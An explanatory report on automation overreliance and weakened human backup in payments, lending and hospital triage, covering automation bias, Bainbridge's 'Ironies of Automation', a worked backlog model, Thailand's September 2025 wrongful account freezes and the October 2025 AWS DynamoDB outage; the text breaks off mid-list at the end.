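# Automation overreliance and the loss of human backup in payments, lending and hospital triage

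## How human backup works and how a small error spreads

Automation overreliance means depending on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It matters most where an organisation has also weakened its human backup, the people who can check, correct or take over an automated decision or service. Banks, lenders and hospitals all face the problem, because software now makes or prepares many decisions that clerks, loan officers and nurses once made alone. An organisation can lose its backup by dismissing its backup staff, or by keeping them but giving them too many cases, too little practice or no authority to overrule the software.

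The danger is an error cascade, in which a small error spreads to many decisions or dependent services before anyone stops it. Fixed rules and simple data matching can cause cascades even without AI, and much of the early research on how people supervise machines comes from aircraft and industrial plants. But AI has increased the exposure. In the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 57% of financial firms were at least piloting AI in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. Some 52% had begun to adopt AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, although 29% were still at the pilot stage. Loss of human oversight was named as a risk by 55% of firms and 42% of regulators, though these figures measure concern rather than how often it has happened.

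### Three services and the people in them

A bank's software scores each transfer for signs of fraud, then releases, holds or blocks it. A lender estimates how likely an applicant is to repay and uses that estimate to approve or refuse the loan. A hospital emergency department triages arriving patients, ranking them by urgency so that doctors see the sickest first. People do much the same jobs in all three places.

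| Job | Payments | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single decisions | An analyst reads a blocked transfer and releases it | An underwriter rereads a refusal close to the cut-off | A nurse confirms or changes the urgency level that the software proposes |
| Hearing complaints | A call handler talks to a customer whose rent did not go out | A loan officer takes an appeal with new payslips | A receptionist hears that a waiting patient is getting worse |
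| Noticing odd patterns | A fraud team sees that one employer's whole payroll has stopped | A branch manager sees that every trader from one market has failed | A senior nurse sees far fewer urgent ratings than on a normal Monday |
| Running the service by hand | Staff release payments from a list, with two signatures | Officers decide from an interview and a paper file | Nurses rank patients with paper forms and a whiteboard |

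Complaints reveal errors in cases that nobody picked for review, but only when the person affected knows about the decision and persists. A customer with a blocked card finds out within minutes. An applicant wrongly refused a loan may never learn that the refusal was a mistake, and the lender never sees the repayments that would have proved it.

Spotting patterns depends on people being close enough to the work to sense that something is wrong. Lloyd Blankfein, the former head of Goldman Sachs, remembers a trading floor where everyone could hear a mistake and the room went quiet when someone made one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Lloyd Blankfein just put his finger on why even Goldman Sachs is...* that Blankfein contrasted that floor with software that can now carry out 70,000 transactions without anyone seeing them. A bank also needs to be able to run the service by hand, even just to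 switch off a faulty system. One interviewee in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* warns that removing AI from live payments or fraud screening with no fallback to keep the service running is itself an operational incident.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives approving a health insurance claim as a suitable use, since accuracy there may matter more than speed. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system runs fully autonomously. Prove AI, a software vendor, notes that the Cambridge researchers also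 count a separate arrangement in which the AI recommends and a person acts. Some writers add a human "over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as setting objectives and reviewing the system's results in bulk.

The number of cases a service handles largely determines which kind of human backup it can staff. A bank with a million payments a day would need about 2,080 people on eight-hour shifts to spend one minute on each, so people look mainly at the payments that the software stops. A triage nurse, by contrast, meets each patient anyway, so keeping the nurse involved in the decision costs little extra. Lenders can fall in between, letting software decide clear applications and sending the rest to an underwriter.

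Having this authority on paper doesn't mean a person can use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases where people couldn't. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the right to override the algorithm's decisions with their own, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.

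Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. It did not use AI. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues, whose framework the EDPS adopts, list what an overseer needs: a working means to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people it affects. By the EDPS's account, Robodebt's staff had the power and understanding to intervene. But management had told them to put throughput ahead of accuracy, and that instruction alone made their review worthless.

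### Why reviewers miss errors

Even a reviewer with time, authority and good intentions can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers call these mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission, terms that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) sets out in a study of AI security auditors. An underwriter who refuses a sound applicant because of a low score makes an error of commission. A nurse who leaves a patient with an unusual heart attack in the waiting room because no alert appeared makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

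The classic evidence comes from aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes 1999 work by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

Automation complacency is the decline in checking that occurs when a system is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing US military cadets with the general public, concludes that a more accurate algorithm can make automation bias more likely.

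Most of the older experiments used automation without AI, so it is unclear how far their results apply to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds evidence of automation bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. A review screen that accepts a decision with one click but requires a written reason for an override therefore pushes staff towards acceptance.

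However, an annotation task has lower stakes than a loan or triage decision, and Bengio and colleagues say the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. There is no general rate that a bank or hospital could use, so each has to measure the bias in its own reviewers.

The rate at which reviewers catch errors matters a good deal. Suppose a lender's model gets 1% of decisions wrong, and reviewers check every decision and catch 80% of the errors. The share of decisions that reach customers with an error is then 1% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2%. If complacency lowers the catch rate to 40%, the share rises to 1% × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6%, or 6,000 errors per million decisions instead of 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A better model may not make up for this. If the model's error rate falls by half to 0.5% and reviewers still catch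 only 40% of errors, 0.3% of decisions reach customers with an error. That is more than the original 0.2%, yet a lender that tracked only the model's accuracy would record an improvement.

The sum leaves out good decisions that reviewers change for the worse, and it assumes that reviewers look for the right errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI recommendations in hiring and lending. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

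### Bainbridge's argument

A firm might hope to fix inattention with reminders, but loss of ability is harder to reverse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the standard account of this loss. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators in process plants and drew some examples from aircraft cockpits.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and takes on two new duties, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Because the system now handles the easy cases, the operator no longer gets the practice they provided.

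Takeover then goes badly for several reasons. Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target, and a person who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, and someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Yet a takeover generally means that something unusual is wrong, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. The first automated plants also relied on the skills of people who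 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" for a deeper reason. If the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

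Operators' loss of knowledge has a counterpart in banks and hospitals, although reviewing a loan file requires nothing like the fine manual control of a chemical process. An underwriter who sees only disputed applications gradually loses a sense of what an ordinary good borrower looks like, and a nurse who always starts from a proposed urgency level gets less practice at forming one. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which suggests that lending, where a decision can often wait a day, should suffer less than payments or triage. She based her argument on earlier studies of operators and did not test the whole claim. Direct evidence on AI is still limited, though Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians' unaided tumour detection was about 6% lower after some months of AI support.

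She also did not think that adding a person always helps. In a study by Ephrath that she describes, performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. That is awkward for a firm that has justified its automation by the salaries it will save.

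### How a fault becomes a cascade

A cascade typically begins with a common fault, a single defect that makes many automated decisions wrong in the same way at the same time. For example, somebody mistypes a threshold, a data feed drops a field, or an updated model misclassifies one type of customer. The software then repeats the error in every case the defect affects. Clerks also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones on different days, and a colleague may get the same case right.

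The fault can also spread from one company to another. Bengio and colleagues point out that applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors rely on a small number of AI models, so a flaw in one model can reach all the services built on it. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt), and the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the industry.

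Speed and volume then make an error more damaging. In 2012, Lichtenberg recalls, a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The software was conventional and predated today's AI agents by years.

People often detect errors late because a wrong automated decision looks just like a right one. A wrongly blocked payment is recorded as prevented fraud until the customer reaches someone by phone. Bainbridge described a related effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

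By the time complaints arrive, they may exceed the firm's review capacity, the number of cases staff can examine properly in a given time. Meanwhile, the errors have spread to services that depend on the first one. A blocked salary leaves a tenant's rent and loan instalment unpaid, the lender records a missed payment, and the tenant's next application gets a lower score from a system that is working correctly. Unblocking the salary does not reverse these consequences, so somebody has to trace and correct each one, usually at another company.

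Agents shorten the time available for catching an error. Without them, one employee might read a fraud alert, a second freeze the account, and a third tell the lending department, each taking half a day to get to it. The delay is inconvenient, but it gives three people a day and a half to spot a mistake. A chain of agents can finish the same steps in under a minute, with each agent accepting the previous one's output unchecked. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can pass between agents, that agents built on the same model may fail together, and that a failure can do harm before anyone can intervene. They also said in February 2026 that evidence of such failures in deployed multi-agent systems was limited.

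According to Lichtenberg, large banks have mostly responded by requiring human sign-off when an agent acts above a set threshold. The Financial Stability Board also lists human or dual approval for high-value transactions among its suggested controls. Such approval guards against one very large mistake but does little about 2,000 small ones that each fall below the threshold.

Some in the industry doubt that approval of individual decisions can survive. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that firms described established control concepts as under strain as generative and agentic systems move into core processes. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for generative AI and want firms to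 assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. Bainbridge had earlier concluded that only a reliable automatic response, such as a stop rule that halts the system at a preset limit, can handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that a process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### A worked example: blocked payments

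A hypothetical bank screens 1,000,000 payments a day and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 500. Its twenty reviewers can each clear 30 wrongly blocked payments a day, so the team can handle 600, 100 more than it receives. For simplicity, the example ignores the time reviewers spend on payments the bank was right to block.

One morning a fault raises the rate of wrong blocks to 0.2%, or 2,000 a day. The other 99.8% of payments are not wrongly blocked, so a dashboard of overall accuracy would barely change. But the reviewers clear only 600 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,400 a day and reaches 7,000 after five days. If they review payments in order, a customer whose payment joins the queue at the end of the fifth day waits nearly twelve days for its release.

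Engineers then repair the fault, and wrong blocks return to 500 a day. The reviewers still have to deal with those, so only their spare 100 cases a day go towards the backlog, and clearing it takes 70 days. In general, when a fault lasts *d* days, the recovery time in days is

*d* × (*f* − *c*) ÷ (*c* − *a*),

where *f* is the number of wrong blocks a day during the fault, *a* the number in normal times and *c* the review capacity. For this bank that is 5 × 1,400 ÷ 100. Each day by which somebody spots the fault sooner takes 14 days off the recovery.

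The denominator is spare capacity, which looks like waste in a quiet month and is the first thing managers target when they cut costs.

| Reviewers | Cases cleared a day | Spare capacity in normal times | Backlog after a five-day fault | Days to clear it after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 750 | 250 | 6,250 | 25 |
| 20 | 600 | 100 | 7,000 | 70 |
| 15 | 450 | none (50 short) | 7,750 | never |

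Five extra reviewers hardly change the size of the backlog, but they cut the recovery time from 70 days to 25. With fifteen reviewers, the bank's backlog grows by 50 cases a day even without a fault, or about 1,500 in a month, and any fault adds to it.

The bank with twenty reviewers could prevent the queue by having each reviewer take 100 cases a day during the fault. In an eight-hour day, they would then have less than five minutes for each case instead of the previous sixteen, and under that pressure it is easiest to leave a blocked payment blocked.

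## Thailand's bank account freezes of September 2025

In September 2025, Thai banks froze money belonging to shopkeepers and street vendors who had unknowingly taken payment from scammers. Shops in several provinces stopped accepting bank transfers, people queued at cash machines, and the authorities spent a weekend rewriting their procedure for releasing the money. Officials attributed the freezes to police orders and a rule for tracing stolen money, and did not mention an AI model.

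### The scams and the tracing rule

More than 70% of Thais use PromptPay, the national instant transfer system, and many pay at market stalls by scanning a QR code with a banking app. Fraud grew along with the system. Victims lost 6 billion baht in the second quarter of 2025 and reported 24,500 cases in June alone, according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025). Scammers move the proceeds through mule accounts, which they have bought or borrowed from other people or opened with someone else's identity.

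Scammers also move the money fast. In The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025), Sethaput Suthiwartnarueput, then governor of the Bank of Thailand, says victims take more than 18 hours on average to notice the fraud, but the money is gone in three minutes. A bank that freezes only the first account to receive the money will usually find it empty.

The Thai Office of the Council of State's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023) therefore required a bank that suspected an account to suspend the transaction and alert the banks that had received the money next. Those banks also had to suspend it immediately, for up to seven days, while the authorities investigated. If the investigators reported nothing in that time, the bank had to lift the hold. A victim who raised the alarm had 72 hours to file a police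 complaint, and the police then had seven days to act.

Two later changes widened the effect of each suspicion. From August 2024 all commercial banks shared suspects' names through a database, the Central Fraud Registry. In a joint press release of September 2024, the Bank of Thailand and the Thai Bankers' Association announced that banks would now act against a person rather than a single account, and could block electronic access to all of that person's accounts until the holder came in to prove the facts. In April 2025 the government amended the decree. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree On Technology Crime* (2025) explains that the amendment left the detailed suspension procedures to regulators and created a technology crime centre that lists names whose accounts banks must suspend. LawPlus' *Financial institutions and business operators are liable to damages* (2025)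 notes that the centre can also suspend transactions itself.

### The net widens

By mid-September 2025 the centre and the banks were tracing money further along the trail to return more of it to victims. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the central bank, acknowledged in The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025) that this had led to more suspensions and affected more people.

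Scammers had meanwhile found a new way to launder money. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), Trairong Phiwpan, head of the police's cyber crime bureau, says they bought goods from honest vendors with stolen money and resold the goods for cash. This made the vendors' accounts part of the money trail. In another trick, a scammer sent 100,000 baht to a child's account, pretended it was a mistake and persuaded the child to forward the money, which led to a freeze.

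According to Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts*, small retailers complained on social media that they had little or no warning and no means of redress. A doctor at a Bangkok government hospital lost the use of nine accounts, including those that received his salary. He said a gang had used his ID number to open an electronic wallet, according to The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025). This is consistent with the 2024 policy of acting against all of a person's accounts at once.

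An unrelated computer fault added to the confusion. Bangkok Bank's *盤谷銀行向各界大衆致歉及補充説明* (2025) explains that the bank's system failed to record some transactions on the evening of 1 September. The bank corrected the balances the next afternoon, but some customers had by then spent more than was in their accounts, and their balances went negative. Other customers saw negative balances because police had ordered banks to hold more money than the accounts contained. Customers could hardly tell whether a negative balance came from the computer fault or a fraud investigation.

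### What was automatic

Software, bank staff and police each had a part in the freezes.

| Step | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| Reacting to an unusual deposit | Banks automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, according to Trairong |
| Passing a suspicion to other banks | Banks entered it in a shared system, and the law required the receiving banks to suspend the money |
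| Ordering further holds | Police and the technology crime centre sent banks accounts or names |
| Tracing money further along the trail | The centre and the banks decided to do this |
| Releasing money | Staff of the centre, the central bank and commercial banks checked cases with police |

In 2024 the trade publication Fintech News Singapore described the registry as "AI-driven", but the official announcement presented it as a system for exchanging data between banks. In September 2025 the central bank was still building the software connections that would automate freezing through the registry, so staff probably still handled part of that work. Some banks may have used machine learning to pick out unusual deposits, but Trairong's description would fit a fixed threshold just as well.

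The case is still a clear example of a common fault, because every bank had to follow the same defective rule and so made the same mistake about the same kind of customer. The rule covered any account that had received money from a mule, which could belong to an accomplice or to a noodle shop where the mule had bought lunch. An employee who had known a vendor for ten years had no obvious power to exempt the vendor's money from the hold. An engineer would have found no bug to fix, because the systems were doing what the authorities had asked, and each wrongful hold added to the count of suspended accounts.

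### How many accounts, and how many mistakes

Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* gives a weekly average of about 10,000 for the month. The authorities said this was not a significant increase, which is hard to reconcile with Daranee's statement that the wider tracing had caught more people. Perhaps the weekly total stayed about the same while more of the suspended accounts belonged to honest merchants, but officials gave no breakdown.

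The much larger figure of 3 million accounts supposedly frozen overnight comes from a central bank announcement on 19 August, weeks before the crisis. It gave a running total of more than 3 million accounts that banks had suspended as of July 2025. At 10,000 accounts a week, reaching that total would take almost six years.

The number of wrongful freezes is much less certain. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on Sunday 14 September and released 11. The Nation reported that most of the others were directly linked to the fraudulent money trail. Pattaya Mail quoted Daranee as saying that only 11 of 100 hotline complaints led to immediate release "due to verification limitations". The first explanation suggests that most complainants were reasonably suspected, and the second that staff could not check their cases quickly enough.

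In a separate count, the digital ministry said more than 1,300 people had asked the centre to unblock an account, but only 300 had supplied the required full name, ID card number, account number and bank. The centre unblocked about 10% of those 300, or some 30 accounts. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the ministry's top civil servant, said the rest showed behaviour consistent with mule accounts.

Neither count shows that nine in ten complainants were criminals. A vendor who sold a refrigerator to a scammer is directly linked to the money trail, and a busy stall's account can look like a mule account because it receives many small payments that are quickly spent on stock. The reviewers judged the holds partly by the same pattern that had triggered them. The counts also exclude anyone who never called, and the thousand callers whose details were incomplete received no verdict.

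### Why release was slow

Suspending money took only a suspicion and a message to the next bank, but a person had to make two checks before releasing it. According to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), reviewers checked whether the account's transactions fitted normal use and whether the holder was on a watchlist kept by the police or the Anti-Money Laundering Office. Victims were reporting more than 1,000 new fraud cases a day, and each could lead to holds on several accounts.

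The faster release process introduced after the crisis is the best evidence that limited review capacity had caused the delays. Before the crisis, releasing an account took three to seven days. On 15 September officials promised to do it within four hours, or one working day at most, for customers who made contact and turned out to have no link to fraud. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* gives the new timetable, with review sessions at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m., each limited to two hours. If staff could check a case in two hours, a customer who waited three days had spent most of that time in a queue. Some of the earlier delay may have been police work, but the police also responded by assigning more officers to complaints.

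In Thailand, a hold expired after seven days unless police found grounds for a formal seizure, a protection that the hypothetical bank with the ever-growing backlog lacked. A week is still a long time for a vendor who needs each day's takings to buy the next day's stock. With 10,000 new holds a week, about 10,000 accounts could be on hold at any one time if every hold ran its full term. If reviewers cleared each one within a day, the number would fall to about 1,400.

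The rest of the repair aimed to reduce the number of people who had to ask for help:

- Banks would notify customers by text message or in their banking app on the night of the suspension, and explain what to do.
- They would hold only money directly connected to a fraud case.
- The central bank would introduce automatic release for innocent customers, even those who had not complained, within about a week.
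- Reviewers would give priority to low-value accounts, such as those holding 100 to 500 baht, and to merchants with regular sales.

The central bank made the one-day limit mandatory for banks in a statement of 17 September, summarised in MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025). Senate committees wanted further measures, including national criteria for identifying mule accounts and an appeals system, which would be a practical counterpart to the legal rights to human review that some countries grant.

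### How fear spread further than the freezes

Shops cannot tell where a customer's money came from, so many refused all transfers, which was the only sure way to avoid illicit money. An electronics shop owner in Uthai Thani stopped taking QR payments because "we can't know which customer is genuine or not". A chicken-rice restaurant in Nakhon Ratchasima put up a sign suspending transfers until further notice. Customers queued at cash machines, some of them worried that their own accounts would be frozen next.

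Banks were suspending about ten thousand accounts a week, a small number in a country of about 66 million people. If 70% of them use PromptPay, that is roughly one account a week for every 4,600 users. Fear of a freeze spread much further, including to shops that had never received a suspicious payment and customers who wanted to pay them. No official estimate in baht compares the damage from the suspensions with the damage from the loss of trust, but the loss of trust almost certainly affected more people.

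This effect differs from a blocked salary leading to a missed rent payment, because it can spread through a rumour or a photograph of a sign, with no money or data passing between victims. Correcting the original error doesn't immediately reverse the effect, since vendors have to believe that the error won't happen again. The vendors' caution was rational. A durian and seafood seller in Khon Kaen took 70–80% of her daily sales by transfer and said that a freeze would leave her unable to buy stock, so a single sale to the wrong customer could have put her out of business.

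Dependence on transfers also limited the move away from digital payments. *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (Chiang Mai Citylife, 2025) reports that vendors at Siriwattana Market said they were still accepting QR codes because customers might not carry cash. One vendor thought her payments were too small to attract a freeze.

Wisit tried to reassure people like her, saying that banks were holding only the suspicious amount and that the rest of the account still worked. He added that most of the transactions under scrutiny ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of baht. But the public had already heard about people locked out of whole accounts, and the central bank's decision to prioritise accounts holding a few hundred baht implied that small holders had been caught as well. According to Kaohoon International, many shops had stopped taking digital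 transfers by 14 September, even legitimate ones.

### The case for a wide net

Daranee defended the breadth of the tracing. She said victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, slightly longer than the governor's figure. By then the criminals have moved the money and bought things with it, so investigators have to "cast a wide net" to recover anything for victims.

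If each account passes stolen money to three others, tracing the money through two transfers reaches 12 accounts, and tracing it through five reaches 363. The longer trace may find money that the shorter one misses, which supports her argument. But the further the money travels, the more likely it is to have entered ordinary trade, so a growing share of the extra accounts will probably belong to shops, landlords and their suppliers.

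Investigators could stop tracing the money when they reach a vendor who has handed over real goods. Trairong's evidence that some vendors staged fake sales for a commission is a reason not to exempt all vendors automatically. Staff would still have to examine each sale.

Daranee makes a persuasive case for imposing holds quickly, but a much less persuasive one for lifting them slowly. A victim's delay in reporting does not justify making a vendor wait several days for a check that takes two hours. The central bank had also planned to slow the movement of money. In August it had announced a default transfer limit of 50,000 baht a day, which banks could adjust to each customer's history.

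It is unclear how much money the wider tracing recovered. Sethaput said action against more than 2.8 million mule accounts had contributed to a 3.3 billion baht fall in fraud losses, but that figure covers the whole campaign. Without a separate figure for the September expansion, nobody can compare the money it returned to victims with the sales merchants lost.

### Since the crisis

Cash withdrawals in September 2025 were high enough to draw questions months later. In Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank attributes the withdrawals to concern over the expanded freezes and says that payment behaviour returned to normal by October. The quick recovery suggests that the emergency measures, or at least the publicity around them, calmed people, but it does not show whether banks met the promised release times.

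New fraud guidelines took effect on 17 December 2025. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025), they require payment providers to support affected customers fairly and swiftly, for example with 24-hour hotlines and clear timeframes, and to report to the central bank any incident that causes widespread customer damage. They also suggest AI as one possible tool for detecting fraud. Better detection could spare some innocent customers a freeze, but providers that use AI will still need people to examine the cases it gets wrong. The law firm's summary mentions no minimum number of reviewers.

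The authorities closed more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). That is about 9,000 a week, though the figure is not directly comparable with the rate of temporary holds because a closure is more final. The government also reported frozen assets of more than 3.6 billion baht, 862 victims assisted and more than 82 million baht in prevented losses. It gave no figure for accounts frozen or closed by mistake.

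The policy has since moved towards faster and broader freezes. Draft criteria would suspend every account an identified mule holds, at every bank, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim complains (Thairath, *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts*, 2026). In September 2026 the central bank and 11 financial bodies agreed a framework that also aims to freeze or close accounts more quickly (Bangkokbiznews, *ธปท.ยกระดับเกมสกัด ‘เงินเทา’ สร้างคอขวดปิดทาง ‘อาชญากรการเงิน’*, 2026). Its goals include protection for legitimate users, as Thailand Business News (2026) reports in *Bank of Thailand Unveils Framework to Shield Financial Sector from Illicit Activities*.

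Freezing accounts before a victim complains would narrow the 18-hour gap that made wide tracing seem necessary. But holds would then begin without the victim's report, one of the few sources of human evidence available at that point. In August 2026 a government spokeswoman acknowledged that the stricter measures might affect innocent citizens and advised them to call the same hotline as in 2025.

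## Three outages in payment and hospital systems, 2024 to 2026

In three outages between 2024 and 2026, software broke and staff had to repair it or work without it. A faulty security update disrupted hospitals in July 2024, Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, and a bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments across the United States in November 2026. These failures differ from the one in Thailand, where banks froze the wrong accounts because their systems correctly followed a bad rule.

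Nobody has shown that an AI decision caused any of the three outages. The Amazon and hospital failures came from conventional software. AI may have contributed indirectly to the bank outage by finding security flaws faster than staff could safely fix them.

### Amazon's cloud, October 2025

Many banks and payment companies rent their computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose busiest group of data centres is in Northern Virginia. AWS runs a database service there called DynamoDB, which its own products also depend on. To use DynamoDB, a program has to look up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numbers computers use to find each other. If the address is missing, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

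AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and changes them constantly as machines join, fail or fill up, which is too much work to do by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that do it. The Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and the Enactor applies it. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so the others can keep working if one fails.

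On the night of 19 October, two of these copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan in force.
2. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took the newest plan, applied it quickly to every address and started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
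4. At the same moment the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was by now out of date, and it did not repeat it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan. Because that plan had just become the live one, all the addresses in the record disappeared with it.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes finish in the wrong order. Running three copies of the Enactor protected AWS if one broke, but this fault occurred between two working copies. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the record.

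### From one missing address to fifteen hours of trouble

The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Seattle time. Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS. By 1:15 a.m. they had temporary fixes in place, some of which repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the job. They restored the full record at 2:25 a.m.

| Seattle | London | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 7:48 a.m. | DynamoDB's address disappears |
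| 12:38 a.m. | 8:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | 10:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | 12:14 p.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | 5:36 p.m. | They switch off the automatic removal of servers that look unhealthy |
| 1:50 p.m. | 9:50 p.m. | Customers can again start new virtual servers normally |
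| 2:20 p.m. | 10:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers repaired the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but full recovery took almost 12 hours more. Most of the delay began with EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a short lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. The leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they cut the incoming work and restarted the software in stages.

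New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them without a connection. Another automated system, which tests whether servers are healthy, detected failures and withdrew capacity that in many cases was working. It restored the capacity when the next test succeeded, then withdrew it again. This switching overloaded the testing system until engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal.

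The hypothetical bank with blocked payments faced a similar recovery problem, but here the queue consisted of requests from machines, and their retries made it longer. The engineers had to reduce the load by deliberately refusing some customers' requests, because adding staff would not have cleared the queue.

AWS's summary names no banks, but press reports that day named Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain, and the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood in the United States. The fault began at 7:48 on a Monday morning in Britain, which was 2:48 a.m. on the American east coast. The main disruption did not fully end until 5:20 p.m. east coast time, so for American payment apps the partial recovery lasted the whole working day.

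A bank's engineers could not fix AWS's address record, so their options depended on what they had set up beforehand. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to pass between them and Virginia. But moving to another region did not always help. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software look up their permissions in Virginia.

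The outage also disrupted Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some agents could not sign in. A bank that ran both its app and its telephone line on the Virginia systems could therefore have lost the service and its human backup at the same time. AWS's own customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account details returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared for that system to stop responding but not for it to return invalid responses, the kind of hidden failure that Bainbridge wanted designers to avoid.

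Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans. It also planned:

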